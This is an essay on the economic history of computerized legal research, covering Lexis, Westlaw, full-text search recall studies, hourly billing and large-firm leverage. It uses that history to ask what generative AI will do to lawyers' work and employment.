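# What the computerization of legal research predicts about generative AI in the professions

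## How law firms staff and price work, and what a historical comparison can predict

American lawyers were among the first professionals whose central tasks moved onto computers. Lexis, a service for searching the text of court decisions, opened in 1973, followed by its rival Westlaw later that decade. From the 1990s, firms bought software for electronic discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over its relevant digital files. Lawyers are now adopting generative AI models, which write text such as memos, contract clauses and summaries on request. Law therefore has about fifty years of experience with software that does part of a professional's job. Did that software shrink the profession, and can we use the answer to predict the effects of generative AI?

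The number of active US lawyers grew more than three and a half times, from 365,875 in 1973 to 1,322,649 in 2024, according to the American Bar Association's *2023-24 National Lawyer Population Survey* (2024). The ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025) gives a figure of 1.37 million for 2025. Employment in the wider legal sector, which includes support staff, reached a record in October 2026, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*.

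Those totals don't show who did the work, what juniors learned from it, or how many lawyers there would have been without the software. Answering any of these questions requires knowing how a law firm makes money.

### The pyramid and the tournament

Most of the evidence comes from large firms, which employ a small part of the profession. *The Elastic Tournament* (Galanter and Henderson, 2008) reports that in 2000 about 74% of American lawyers worked in private practice, nearly half of those on their own, and that firms of more than a hundred lawyers employed 10.5% of the profession. But large firms matter more to new lawyers, since before the financial crisis the two hundred largest planned to hire about a quarter of a year's law graduates.

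Equity partners own a law firm and divide its profits. Associates are salaried lawyers, usually in their first decade of practice. *Tournament of Lawyers* (Galanter and Palay, 1991) describes the relation between the two groups as a promotion tournament. Partners with more work than they can do themselves hire inexperienced graduates and supervise them on the firm's cases. After some years the firm promotes the best of them to partner, and the rest leave under a rule called "up or out".

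This arrangement makes firms grow. A new partner has enough expertise to keep several other lawyers busy, so the firm must hire associates to work for the new partner as well as replace the one it promoted. In a firm with three associates for each partner, one promotion creates four vacancies.

By 2008 the promotion tournament had loosened. Galanter and Henderson describe a small core of owners inside a much larger "mantle" of employed lawyers: associates, permanent associates who are no longer competing for promotion, and non-equity partners, who have the title but earn mainly a salary and own no share of the firm. Firms also used contract lawyers, hired by the hour or the project. Galanter and Henderson found that the number of partners rose smoothly over the decades, while associate hiring followed the business cycle. Junior hiring alone is therefore a poor measure of technology's effect,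 because it also rises and falls with the economy.

Leverage is the number of lawyers who are not equity partners for each equity partner. Miranda (2026), in *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis*, a commentary on Thomson Reuters' index of law firm finances, distinguishes it from demand leverage, which is the number of hours a group of lawyers works for each hour equity partners work. A firm with 100 equity partners who each bill 1,500 hours and 300 other lawyers who each bill 1,800 has a leverage of 3 and a demand leverage of 3.6. If software cuts the other lawyers' hours to 1,440 each, demand leverage drops to 2.88 while leverage stays at 3, since nobody has left. Demand leverage can also rise because equity partners bill less. Some counts group non-equity partners with equity partners, which lowers the firm's leverage.

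### Charging by the hour

Under hourly billing, a client pays for lawyers' time, not for the result. *How law firms ended up with the billable hour model* (Jones, 2025) traces the practice to Reginald Heber Smith, who in 1913 had to run about 2,000 cases a year at the Boston Legal Aid Society on very little money. Smith had each lawyer's hours recorded for each case, and the society cleared 65% more cases than the year before. The idea spread slowly. The American Bar Association's *The 1958 Lawyer and his 1938 Dollar* (1958), a pamphlet on the economics of practice, had chapters on time records and hourly rates, but most firms still charged fixed fees, took a share of winnings, or billed a single unexplained sum for services rendered. Hourly billing became standard only in the 1970s.

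Scholars disagree about why hourly billing became the norm. *Time and Money* (1999) traces it to the federal court rules of 1938, which broadened discovery and made the cost of a lawsuit harder to predict. Lawyers who disliked that risk passed it to clients by charging for time. Choi (2018), in *In Defense of the Billable Hour*, argues that clients wanted hourly bills so they could check on their lawyers. In the 1970s companies built up their own legal departments, whose lawyers could read an itemized bill and dispute it. Choi's account fits the timing better, since the broader discovery rules came some three decades before hourly billing became the norm. It also explains why some small specialist firms avoid hourly billing even though they are the least able to absorb a cost overrun. Their clients rarely buy such work and could not judge the hours.

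If Choi is right, clients will soon notice when software saves their law firms time. A company lawyer who knows that a research memo used to take ten hours will question a bill for ten hours once a program does half the work.

### What saved hours do to profit

Suppose an associate bills 1,800 hours a year at $600 and costs the firm $500,000. The firm takes in $1,080,000, and the partners gain $580,000. The cost figure is about right for a junior at a top firm. The *Business of Law Module Supplement* (2020), a teaching handout from the National Association for Law Placement, adds $50,000 for benefits and $200,000 for overhead to an associate's salary. Milbank, a New York firm whose pay scale others tend to match, raised its starting salary to $235,000 in June 2026, according to the memo in Above the Law's *2026 Salary Announcement* (2026). With benefits and overhead, that comes to $485,000.

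If software removes a fifth of the hours and the rate stays the same, the associate bills 1,440 hours and brings in $864,000. The salary and the rent have not changed, so the partners' gain falls 37%, to $364,000. The result is worse when the margin is thinner. In NALP's example, an associate costs $410,000 and bills 1,800 hours at $300 an hour. The firm collects 85% of those billings, so it earns $49,000 from the associate. With a fifth fewer hours, it would lose about $43,000.

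So a firm that bills by the hour and has no more work waiting has a reason not to adopt the tool. If it adopts the tool anyway, it can try to raise its rate. At $750 an hour, a rise of 25%, the 1,440 hours bring in the same $1,080,000 as before, and the firm keeps the whole saving. At any rate between $600 and $750, the firm and the client share the saving. Or the firm can hold its rate and look for 360 more hours of work per associate, a 25% increase in business.

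Cutting staff recovers only part of the profit that partners lose when work takes fewer hours. Five associates used to bill 9,000 hours and earn the partners $2.9 million. The same work now takes 7,200 hours, enough for four associates. The partners would earn $1.82 million by keeping all five and $2.32 million by keeping four, which is still a fifth less than before.

Fixed fees reverse the incentive. If the clients of those five associates had agreed to pay $5.4 million for the work however long it took, the firm could do it with four associates and make a profit of $3.4 million, 17% more than before.

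Real firms differ from this sketch in ways that mostly weaken the reason to hold back. Partners often strike hours off a bill before the client sees it, and a tool that removes only those hours doesn't reduce the firm's revenue. A rival with the software may offer the whole job for less, and then the firm must choose between losing 360 hours and losing all 1,800. The sketch also ignores how long an associate takes to become profitable. The Canadian Bar Association's *The complex conundrum of cash and lawyer compensation* reports that managing partners of large Canadian firms estimate a new lawyer takes three to five years to pay back the firm's investment. A firm that hires fewer beginners now therefore gives up income several years later.

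Employment, leverage, the training of juniors and the volume of legal work need not change together. Suppose software cuts the associate hours each matter takes by a fifth. A firm that drops one associate in five reduces employment and leverage, while a firm that finds a quarter more business maintains both and does more work. In either firm, the lost hours may be the ones in which juniors used to learn the job.

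### From productivity to jobs

Whether the extra business exists depends on how clients respond to price. Economists measure this by demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the work clients buy when its price falls by one percent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives the simplest route from there to employment. Let A be output per hour of labor, w the hourly wage, p the price of a unit of output, and D(p) the amount that customers buy at that price. The hours of labor needed are

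L = D(p) / A

If competition pushes the price down to the cost of labor, then p = w / A, so a rise in A lowers the price in step. With a constant elasticity ε, purchases grow in proportion to A^ε. Each unit takes 1/A as much labor as before, which gives

hours after ÷ hours before = A^(ε − 1)

If a given piece of work takes a fifth fewer hours, A = 1/0.8 = 1.25. Total hours then fall by about 11% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by about 12% at 1.5. At an elasticity of 1 they do not change, because clients spend the whole saving on more legal work.

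A depends on task share, the fraction of a lawyer's hours spent on one kind of task. Software that halves research time gives A = 1.25 if research takes up 40% of those hours, but only about 1.05 if it takes up 10%.

Elasticity also changes as prices fall. Bessen's main example is cotton cloth. Over the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. By the time of later gains, customers already had most of the cloth they wanted, and the number of production workers in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Legal work probably includes both kinds of demand. A company that must answer a lawsuit will not buy much more legal work because the price fell, whereas a tenant who could never afford a lawyer might now hire one.

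All this assumes that prices fall in step with productivity, but they might not. The firm that raised its rate to $750 charges the same for the work as before, so its client buys the same amount and hours fall by 20% whatever the elasticity. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the price falls by about 11% instead of 20%.

| Demand elasticity | Price falls in step | Price falls about half as much | Price does not fall |
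|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% | −15% | −20% |
| 1.0 | 0% | −11% | −20% |
| 1.5 | +12% | −5% | −20% |

*Change in total hours when output per hour rises by a quarter.*

The bottom row matters most for lawyers. Even quite responsive demand does not save the hours if firms keep half the gain.

Legal fees can stay high for several reasons. Bar associations could set minimum fees until 1975, when the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar*. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) describes a newer mechanism. In its model, an expensive firm competes with a cheaper one, and clients allow AI on some matters and forbid it on others. AI improves the cheaper firm's offer on the matters where clients allow it. If those clients are also more sensitive to price, they leave the expensive firm. It then makes the most profit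 by charging its remaining clients more, even though it has less work.

A law firm's average hourly rate can rise even if the firm changes none of its prices. Suppose it sells 500 hours at $1,000 and 500 at $600, an average of $800. If it loses half of the cheaper hours, the average rises to about $867.

Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 revenue at the largest American firms grew 13% on nearly flat hours, while demand grew faster at cheaper firms. Thomson Reuters' *The $1,000 barrier* adds that corporate clients paid less per hour on average in a year when rates rose 7.3%, because they moved work to less expensive firms. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI, but this pattern does not obviously favor its products. Because clients move work between firms, one firm's rates are weak evidence about the price of legal work. It is unclear how much AI contributed to these changes, and Zhang and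 colleagues say that much of the shift between firms began earlier.

### What one case can show

The formula changes productivity and holds everything else still. The historical record offers no such period. Lexis arrived in the same decade as the hourly bill, the large corporate legal department and the end of minimum fees. The number of lawyers was also already climbing: the American Bar Association's series rises by 12% between 1970 and 1973, before Lexis could have mattered. (The earlier years are shaky. From 1965 to 1970 the series goes up by almost exactly 5,368 lawyers every year, which looks like someone filling in between two real counts.)

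Law firms were adopting the second wave of software, which sorted documents, around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. After the crisis, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, companies bought less outside legal work and relied more on their own lawyers, and law firms responded by cutting jobs, changing the mix of staff and adjusting their prices. A drop in junior hiring in those years could come from the recession, from lasting changes in clients' habits, or from the software, and a national total is not enough to separate these causes.

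Comparisons within the period give better evidence. To test whether AI had led more people to go to federal court without a lawyer, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts, so that anything affecting both groups in a district would cancel out. By 2025 the share of ordinary cases with a self-represented party had risen 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' share, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. This method leaves far fewer alternative explanations, though something else that affected only ordinary cases could still account for the result.

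Billable hours in patent and tax work were falling before generative AI became widely available, so anyone whose data began in 2022 could have mistakenly blamed the fall on AI. To avoid the same mistake with Lexis and discovery software, a researcher would check whether a change began before the tool was introduced and whether it was larger in the tasks and firms that used the tool most.

If the number of lawyers grew while software took over much of their searching, that one case is enough to show that automating a core task does not have to shrink an occupation. It can also show how the gains were divided, for example whether clients paid less or partners kept more. But it cannot provide an elasticity to use in the formula for 2026, because elasticities change over time, as cotton's did between 1850 and 1990, and because the software that found cases for lawyers in the 1980s did not write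 their briefs.

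## Lexis and Westlaw, 1967 to 2005: from printed digests to full-text search

American courts decide new cases partly by following old ones, so a lawyer preparing an argument has to find earlier decisions on the same point and check that no later court has overruled them. Until the 1970s lawyers did this with books. Stewart (1976), in *Computerized Research in the Law*, a guide for state attorneys general, put the total at over three million decisions, with about 30,000 added each year.

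Lawyers searched that stock using three kinds of book: reporters, which contained the full text of opinions in the order the courts issued them; digests, which summarized the opinions by subject; and citators, which listed the later cases that cited each case. *The Evolution of Research* (Foster and Kennedy, 2000) traces case reports back to thirteenth-century England and notes that Little, Brown & Company published a national digest from the 1850s through the 1870s. American lawyers came to rely on the set created by John B. West, a law book salesman who began publishing the decisions of several Midwestern states together in 1879. By 1887 his company published every state and federal appellate decision that the courts thought worth printing. West's editors wrote a headnote, a short summary, for each point of law in an opinion and filed it under one of about 100,000 subject headings called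 key numbers. The citators grew out of gummed strips that Frank Shepard began selling in 1873, which Illinois lawyers pasted into their reporters.

Kuh (2008), in *Electronically Manufactured Law*, divides print research into eleven steps. A lawyer who wanted to argue that a prisoner's bail was too high, for example, went to the library, picked the digest for her state and looked up the key numbers that covered bail. She read the summaries under them, then checked the supplements for newer cases. She found each promising case in its reporter volume and took notes or made a photocopy. Then she looked the case up in Shepard's bound volumes and every later pamphlet, where letter codes showed how later courts had treated it. If she found another useful case there, she went back to the shelves for it. The process was slow, but junior lawyers learned some law from it.

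Some questions were impractical to research on paper. Finding every opinion by a particular judge meant pulling every volume that might contain one. New law also fit poorly under existing headings. In 1952 Congress required patented inventions to be "non-obvious", and most patent infringement cases since then had touched on that requirement. Stewart reports that as late as 1966 no legal index had an entry for the word.

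### From the Ohio bar to Lexis

In 1964 the Ohio State Bar Association began a three-year inquiry into whether computers could find cases, and it decided that no existing system was good enough. In 1967 it set up a non-profit company, which hired Data Corporation, a technology firm in Dayton, to adapt a retrieval program the firm had built for other purposes.

Mead, a paper manufacturer, bought Data Corporation the next year without much idea of what it was getting. Richard Giering, who had developed the retrieval program, tells the story in an interview with Bjørner and Ardito (2004), *Online Before the Internet, Part 6*. Mead hired the consultants Arthur D. Little, whose two leading men on the job were lawyers, and they recommended the legal research market. Giering wanted to sell the system for every kind of data, but Jerome Rubin, one of the two lawyers, wanted to sell only law and won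 the argument in 1971. His team rebuilt the screens and search commands for lawyers on top of Giering's file structure. Mead launched the result as Lexis on April 2, 1973, with the law of Ohio and New York and a library of federal tax material.

Computers had searched legal texts before Lexis. The University of Pittsburgh had loaded Pennsylvania's statutes onto a computer to compile the state's health laws, and from the early 1960s the Air Force ran a service that searched federal material. But those searches ran in batches, so a government lawyer sent in a question, waited for a printout, and had to start again if the question was a bad one. A Lexis subscriber at a terminal saw the result within seconds and could rephrase the question at once.

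### How a full-text search works

Full-text search finds documents by the words they contain, with no editor to file them under subjects. The computer first builds an index. Stewart gives figures for Pennsylvania's statutes, which ran to 6,230,520 words in 31,113 sections. Leaving out 112 common words such as "the" and "of" removed 45% of the text. The rest used 23,979 different words, each with its own index entry. For every occurrence of a word, the computer stored the document, the paragraph, the sentence, and the position in the sentence.

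To search for one word, the computer then reads that word's list of addresses. For two words joined by "and", it compares their lists and keeps the documents that appear on both. For two words within a certain distance of each other, it also compares their positions.

In Stewart's example, a lawyer researching the bail argument types "habeas corpus", the name of the procedure for challenging detention, and finds 1,638 New York cases. Adding "bail" cuts the number to 67. Requiring "excessive" or "unreasonable" within five words of "bail" leaves eight cases, and the first is exactly on point.

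What did that query miss? Suppose four opinions in the collection mention habeas corpus and bail and include the sentences below, which are invented.

| Sentence in the opinion | About high bail? | Does the query find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bail was excessive. | Yes | Yes |
| The sum demanded for his release is far beyond the prisoner's means. | Yes | No: the judge used other words |
| Bail stands at an amount that the prisoner, with good reason, calls unreasonable. | Yes | No: the words are too far apart |
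| Excessive delay in granting bail kept him in jail. | No | Yes |

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, here one in three. Precision is the share of found documents that are relevant, here one in two. Allowing fifteen words instead of five would catch the third sentence but also let in more cases about delay. Searching for the root of a word has the same drawback. "Care" brings in "careful" and "careless", but also "career" and "caretaker". *Computer-Assisted Legal Research*, an early analysis of Lexis, observes that full-text search frees researchers from the constraints of the index but makes them depend on the wording of the documents.

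A human indexer can file a malpractice case under the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which holds a surgeon responsible for the whole operating team, even if the judge never used the phrase. A full-text search for the phrase would miss that case. A lawyer can see and skip the irrelevant cases a search returns, but she can't see the relevant ones it misses.

### What lawyers thought they had found

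The best-known measurement of how much full-text search misses used documents from a lawsuit rather than case law. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports a test of STAIRS, an IBM program, on the files of a company defending a large suit. The files contained just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the suit as the $237 million dispute over the building of San Francisco's BART rail system.

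The two main defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into queries, searched, and sent the lawyers copies of what they found. The lawyers graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask the paralegals to search again as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it was satisfactory, meaning the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

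Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents the lawyers had missed by randomly sampling the parts of the database where they expected to find them. They mixed these samples with the documents the lawyers had retrieved, so that the lawyers did not know which came from their own searches. Over the 40 requests measured, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. The lawyers had believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents. The 20% is an upper limit because the samples covered only part of the database.

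The searches missed documents because people described the same things in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident. Employees who criticized what had happened called it an accident, while those who might be to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. A device that some documents called "trap correction" appeared elsewhere as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than forty hours at the terminal tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time. They also had a lawyer search instead of a paralegal on five of the requests. Recall was 15% instead of 11%, a difference that could be due to chance.

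Large collections make this worse. A single word brings back thousands of documents, so the searcher adds more words, and each one excludes some relevant documents along with the junk. Blair and Maron put this into a formula. Let the searcher think of each useful word with probability 0.7, and let a relevant document contain it with probability 0.7. A query requiring five such words then finds a given relevant document with probability

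0.7^10 ≈ 0.028

or less than 3%. This treats the words as independent, which is too pessimistic, since an opinion that contains "bail" is more likely than most to contain "excessive". Searchers also run many queries and pool the results, which is how the paralegals reached 20%.

Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automatic retrieval whose own earlier tests had been favorable, replied the next year that such recall was typical of working systems and even rather good (Salton 1986). His point has some force, because Blair and Maron did not test a human-made index on the same files. They showed that full-text search missed most of what the lawyers wanted, but not that a digest would have missed less.

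The 20% figure probably doesn't apply very well to Lexis. Judges write in a more standard vocabulary than engineers protecting themselves in office memos, and a lawyer looking for precedent doesn't need every relevant case, since one good one leads to others through its citations. The result is more worrying for discovery, where the aim is to find nearly everything. The overconfidence does carry over. Blair reports that IBM claimed recall of 80 to 90% based on internal studies. He also reports that the BART defendants persuaded the other side that they had better control of the documents, and that this was one reason the other side settled.

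### Why West kept its headnotes

West Publishing learned of Lexis in March 1972, when Rubin announced it at a conference in Atlanta. Bill Voedisch, a programmer who worked at West from 1970 to 1996, describes what followed in *WESTLAW ... an early history* (2015). Building a system from scratch would have taken four years or more, so West licensed one from Queen's University in Ontario. Some people at West worried that following Lexis would only make the printed books obsolete sooner. West's president, Dwight Opperman, answered that if the books were going to be replaced, West had to be the company that replaced them.

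Westlaw went live in April 1975, with the law school at Case Western Reserve University as its first customer. It contained only headnotes, partly because West already had its digests on computer. West's editors also argued that a search of headnotes should find more of the relevant cases, because hundreds of judges use different words for the same point of law, while the headnotes describe it in fairly consistent language. The key number on any one headnote also leads to others that share none of the search terms. West's lead editor said he would beat an experienced Lexis user every time.

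Customers still wanted the full text. In November 1976 Opperman gave the developers until January 1978 to supply it, and they met the deadline. West kept the headnotes attached to the opinions, and Voedisch says that they increased the number of cases a search found by 15%. That figure comes from West's own sales material, with no explanation of how West measured it. Some increase is plausible, though, because a headnote gives each case a second set of words to match, and the searchers in the BART case missed documents that used different wording. Westlaw had started with the index and added the full text later, although Blair and Maron describe it as a company that had "now begun" to add human index terms to full text.

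So the work of the human indexers outlasted the software that was supposed to make it unnecessary, and became West's selling point against Lexis. Voedisch also says that nobody at West lost a job to automation, a goal Opperman had set. This is a loyal employee's recollection, but it is consistent with the company's sales, since West shipped more books in 1996 than in any earlier year.

### Prices and forecasts

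In 1976 a Lexis subscriber paid $2,550 for installation and training. One plan required at least $1,000 of use a month and charged $97 an hour for research at peak times, or $48 off-peak. Lexis added a surcharge of $195 an hour for the time the computer spent searching, but searches took seconds, so this came to only a few dollars. Westlaw opened at $1,200 a month plus $2.50 a search. Ohio's was the only attorney general's office in the country using Lexis. It spent $1,600 a month and tightly restricted access after that. At the peak rate, this bought about sixteen hours a month for the whole office.

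If a lawyer's time was worth $50 an hour, an hour on Lexis cost roughly $150 including the lawyer's time, so it saved money only if it replaced more than three hours in the library. If it replaced five, research time fell by 80% but cost fell by only 40%, before counting the monthly minimum. Firms that billed by the hour had a further reason to hesitate, because faster research left them fewer hours to bill.

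Some of the founders had expected computer research to help solo lawyers and small firms compete with big ones. According to Foster and Kennedy, it was so expensive that at first only larger firms used it. Voedisch describes West seeking small firms' business from 1979 with telephone connections and lower prices, while Mead dismissed such firms as unable to pay. Both accounts can be right, since some small firms evidently did sign up, but in 2000 Foster and Kennedy still described services priced for solo lawyers as recent.

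Other forecasts were more accurate. Lawyers, judges and publishers at an American Bar Association workshop in the mid-1970s agreed that automated search would last and would spread through the states. Like Stewart, they expected it to supplement books rather than replace them, and for about twenty years it did. By the 2000s law librarians were reporting that most students used only automated search. Lee Peoples, a law librarian who tested students on both methods, wrote that the printed digest was "dead to these students before they learn it exists".

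Stewart's guide answers the questions lawyers typically asked about the new systems. These questions covered accuracy, training, value for money, price and implementation, but not whether an office would need fewer lawyers.

### Time saved and opinions to read

The highest estimate of time saved that Stewart found among the proponents was 80%, and it covered only searching and retrieval. Reading the cases and deciding what they meant took as long as before. Participants at the Atlanta conference had also distinguished searching, which the systems did, from research, which they considered the lawyer's job.

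Even if the proponents' figure is right, the effect on a lawyer's total output is modest. If searching took 10% of a lawyer's hours, cutting it by 80% would raise output per hour by about 9%. Research takes up only a small part of the time lawyers bill, so the true gain was probably smaller. If the elasticity of demand for legal work was anywhere near one, a gain of this size would hardly change the number of lawyers.

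Search also created work. When the Air Force service surveyed its users, two thirds of those who replied said their research would have been practically impossible by ordinary means. These users were asking questions nobody had bothered to ask before, such as how a given judge had ruled on similar facts or whether a company had faced a certain kind of suit.

Lexis and Westlaw eventually gave lawyers far more to read than print had. In 1976, Lexis held federal appeals court decisions only from 1959 on and trial court decisions only from 1970 on, much less than a good library. Over the next decades, both services grew well beyond print, partly by adding "unpublished" opinions, which courts had decided not to print as precedent. The federal courts had limited publication from the 1960s on to save shelf space and research time. Before the services added these opinions, normally only the parties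 saw them, though a frequent litigant such as the government could build up a collection. Foster and Kennedy searched Lexis for prisoners' habeas corpus cases in one federal appeals court since the start of 1998. Of the 77 decisions they found, 15 were unpublished.

Lawyers then began citing these opinions, often in breach of court rules. A new federal rule, which took effect in December 2006, allowed them to cite unpublished federal appeals decisions in every circuit. Kuh uses the drafting committee's records to show how much the databases mattered. Critics feared that frequent litigants would have an unfair advantage, and the chair of the parent committee replied that the opinions were now widely available on Westlaw and Lexis. This is the clearest change in the law traceable to computer research, and it gave careful lawyers more opinions to check.

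### Librarians and secretaries

Neither Stewart nor Voedisch counted the jobs of librarians or secretaries, so the evidence here concerns their tasks. Lexis threatened librarians by design, since Giering says his team did not want anyone between the information and the person who needed it. In practice, there were still intermediaries for years. The Air Force service put every request through a staff attorney, one large Ohio firm trained law students to run searches for its lawyers, and the Ohio attorney general had a terminal supervisor. Printed books also kept arriving, and someone had to shelve them and file the supplements. Search seems to have added tasks for library staff well before it took any away, and by the 2000s librarians were also teaching students to search.

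The word processor mattered more to secretaries than Lexis or Westlaw did. Stewart describes how typists used to retype the whole of a draft law again and again. With the new software they changed only the altered words, and the computer redid the margins and page numbers. Lexis and Westlaw saved no typing because they moved lawyers' library research to a screen, and lawyers had not been dictating that research to secretaries.

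The effects of word processing and online search are hard to separate in job statistics because both soon ran on the same machine. In 1979 West began working with the makers of word processors to connect their equipment to Westlaw, starting with the CPT 8000 and later adding Wang and others. A small firm could then buy one device for typing and research. If the number of secretaries per lawyer fell after that, word processing is the likelier cause, because it directly reduced the work secretaries had to do. Search may have contributed a little by getting lawyers used to a keyboard. Rubin reportedly believed that lawyers could neither type nor spell, and wanted a terminal that would do most of the typing for them.

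### Did search change how lawyers reason?

Some scholars thought the largest effect would be on legal thinking. West's digest divided law into subjects such as contracts, torts, property and crimes, which Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of Harvard Law School, had made the core of the first year of law school. The legal scholar Robert Berring argued that generations of lawyers who learned the law through this index came to see law as one orderly system. Word search lets lawyers bypass the index, and they run into stray and contradictory decisions. Berring predicted that this would "nakedly expose the myth of the common law". The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson similarly argued that the key numbers had helped to form the idea of law as a system.

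Kuh tries to make more exact predictions, using psychological research on how labels and categories affect judgment. If a tenant's ceiling falls in, a lawyer using the digest has to decide early whether the matter is one of contract, tort or property, and then reads cases under a heading that identifies their subject. A lawyer who searches for "tenant" and "ceiling" gets cases of all three kinds without that guidance. Kuh expects lawyers who search by keyword to choose more varied legal theories for similar facts. Kuh also expects them to bring more weak arguments, because they can nearly always find some opinion that contains the right words.

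Peter Schanck argued from his own research experience that headnotes and key numbers had little or no effect on the content of the law. Nazareth Pantaloni denied that printed indexes had ever made lawyers conform much. Many lawyers started from a treatise or a case they already knew. Kuh answers that even these lawyers usually went to the digest at some point.

The studies that compare books with databases are small. Peoples gave 28 law students questions to answer with books and with databases. The students did slightly better with books on questions about facts and slightly better with databases on questions about abstract rules, the opposite of a common prediction. Overall they got more answers right with books, yet, much like the lawyers in the BART case, they were sure that word search was more effective.

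Elizabeth McKenzie and Susan Vaughn studied Massachusetts cases with no precedent, where lawyers had to argue from policy or by analogy. Slaw's *Does Computerized Research Change How Lawyers Think?*, which reprints an abstract of the work, says that lawyers and judges used analogy "much more frequently" before computers. Kuh reports that 56.25% of briefs used analogy in 1956 to 1965, compared with 47.69% in 1993 to 2003. The second figure matches 31 briefs out of 65, and if both samples were about that size, a gap this wide could easily arise by chance. Much else also changed in legal practice over those forty years. Berring compared Supreme Court opinions from 1899 and 1999 and found the later ones longer, more convoluted and more likely to cite sources other than cases and statutes, but much else changed over that period as well.

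The most careful test found no effect of computerized search on citations. In *Assessing the Influence of Computer-Assisted Legal Research*, Hellyer (2005) checked other writers' predictions about citations against 180 opinions of the California Supreme Court. If search had changed the court's habits, its opinions should have cited more cases, more recent cases, or more cases from other states, but they did not. They also did not cite more secondary works or electronic sources.

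This counts against the bolder claims, but a state supreme court is where one would least expect a change, because it always had a good library and clerks to use it. Citation counts also cannot test Kuh's first prediction, which concerns the theories that lawyers choose. Comparing small firms' briefs from before and after they first subscribed would be a better test, since a firm with a few shelves of reporters gained far more from a terminal than a court did.

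## Partners, associates and leverage in large firms, 1978 to 2012

Staffing is a better place than court opinions to look for the effects of computers, because a firm that needs fewer hours from its juniors can hire fewer of them. Some evidence supports the popular view that databases and word processors let each partner direct more associates, and that firms came to have more associates per partner, but the evidence on Lexis itself is thin. The dates alone rule out most of the related claim that better software later did the associates' work and brought that ratio back down.

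### Partners and associates in the 250 largest firms

The National Law Journal, a trade newspaper, has listed the 250 largest American firms by number of lawyers since 1978. Using the averages per firm in those lists, Galanter and Henderson found that the number of partners grew smoothly while the hiring of associates was cyclical. Firms adopted Lexis, word processors, personal computers and email during those years, and none of these had an obvious effect on the growth of partnerships.

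The averages probably exaggerate growth a little, because a firm that shrinks drops off the list and two firms that merge become one large firm without hiring anybody. Growth also varied widely among firms. For the 129 firms on the list in both 1979 and 2007, the increase in the number of partners between those years ranged from 57% to 1,782%.

Galanter and Henderson compared the ten firms whose partnerships had grown least since 1978 with 107 others. The ten averaged 2.59 associates per partner, compared with 1.39 at the others. All but one of the ten were in New York, and most were very profitable. Firms of this type, such as Cravath, Swaine & Moore, promoted few associates and offered those few a great deal of money. A Cravath partner said in 1981 that the firm's growth was "limited by the number of people we can effectively train".

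Both groups could buy the same databases and word processors, so the nearly two-to-one gap between them must come mostly from something else, such as the kind of work they did and how freely they promoted associates. Some of the gap may come from how firms count partners. If a firm gives its senior associates the title of non-equity partner, its ratio of associates to partners falls although the same people do the same work.

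Associates' share of all lawyers in the 250 firms peaked at more than 60% in 1988, according to later work by William Henderson reported in the ABA Journal's *Is the law firm pyramid collapsing?* The share was already falling when firms began buying electronic discovery software in the 1990s. Henderson told Above the Law that the graph of this share shocked him, because everyone described the large firm as a business built on associates.

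ABA Journal also reports that these firms had fewer associates than partners from 2008 on. Henderson's 2012 essay *From Big Law to Lean Law* gives figures that are hard to reconcile with this. In 2011 the 250 firms had 126,293 lawyers, of whom 59,574 were associates and 13,332 were neither associates nor partners, which leaves about 53,400 partners. Perhaps one calculation averages each firm's percentages and the other adds up all the lawyers. Even by Henderson's figures, associates had fallen to 47% of the firms' lawyers.

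### Fewer associates, more leverage

The other common measure went the opposite way. Henderson reports that the hundred firms with the highest revenue had 2.87 lawyers for each equity partner in 1994 and 4.49 in 2011. His figures count equity partners as lawyers. Leverage excludes them, so it rose from 1.87 to 3.49.

A hypothetical firm shows how both can be true. It starts with 40 equity partners and 60 associates and doubles in size over two decades, ending with proportions close to those of real large firms in 2011.

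| | At the start | Two decades later |
|---|---|---|
| Equity partners | 40 | 45 |
| Non-equity partners | 0 | 39 |
| Associates | 60 | 94 |
| Staff lawyers and others | 0 | 22 |
| Associates as a share of all lawyers | 60% | 47% |
| Associates per partner of either kind | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Leverage | 1.50 | 3.44 |

Measured by ownership, the pyramid has become much steeper, since each owner now profits from the work of more than three other lawyers instead of one and a half. It looks flatter if only associates are counted. The two measures differ because firms have added experienced lawyers between the associates and the owners.

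Large firms quickly adopted the non-equity tier. In 1993, 42.4% of the 250 largest firms reported having at least one non-equity partner, and by 2007 the figure was 74.8%. Galanter and Henderson also report that in fiscal year 2005 the 200 firms with the highest revenue added 148 equity partners, for a total of 26,903, and 1,455 non-equity partners, a rise of 13.5%. Henderson told Above the Law that non-equity partners often serve as permanent substitutes for midlevel and senior associates. If so, part of the fall in associates' share came from experienced lawyers staying at their firms under a different title.

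### Why firms filled the middle

Growing demand from corporations explains why large firms got bigger, but not why their staffing mix changed, since they could have hired more of everyone in the old proportions.

Competition for partners explains more. In 1977 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on lawyers' advertising, and lawyers became more willing to talk to the press. Two new publications, The American Lawyer and the National Law Journal, began reporting firms' earnings. By the mid-1980s The American Lawyer was ranking firms each year by revenue and listing their profits per partner, so partners could see what a rival firm might pay. Partners who controlled clients could then move to a firm that paid more, or threaten to do so.

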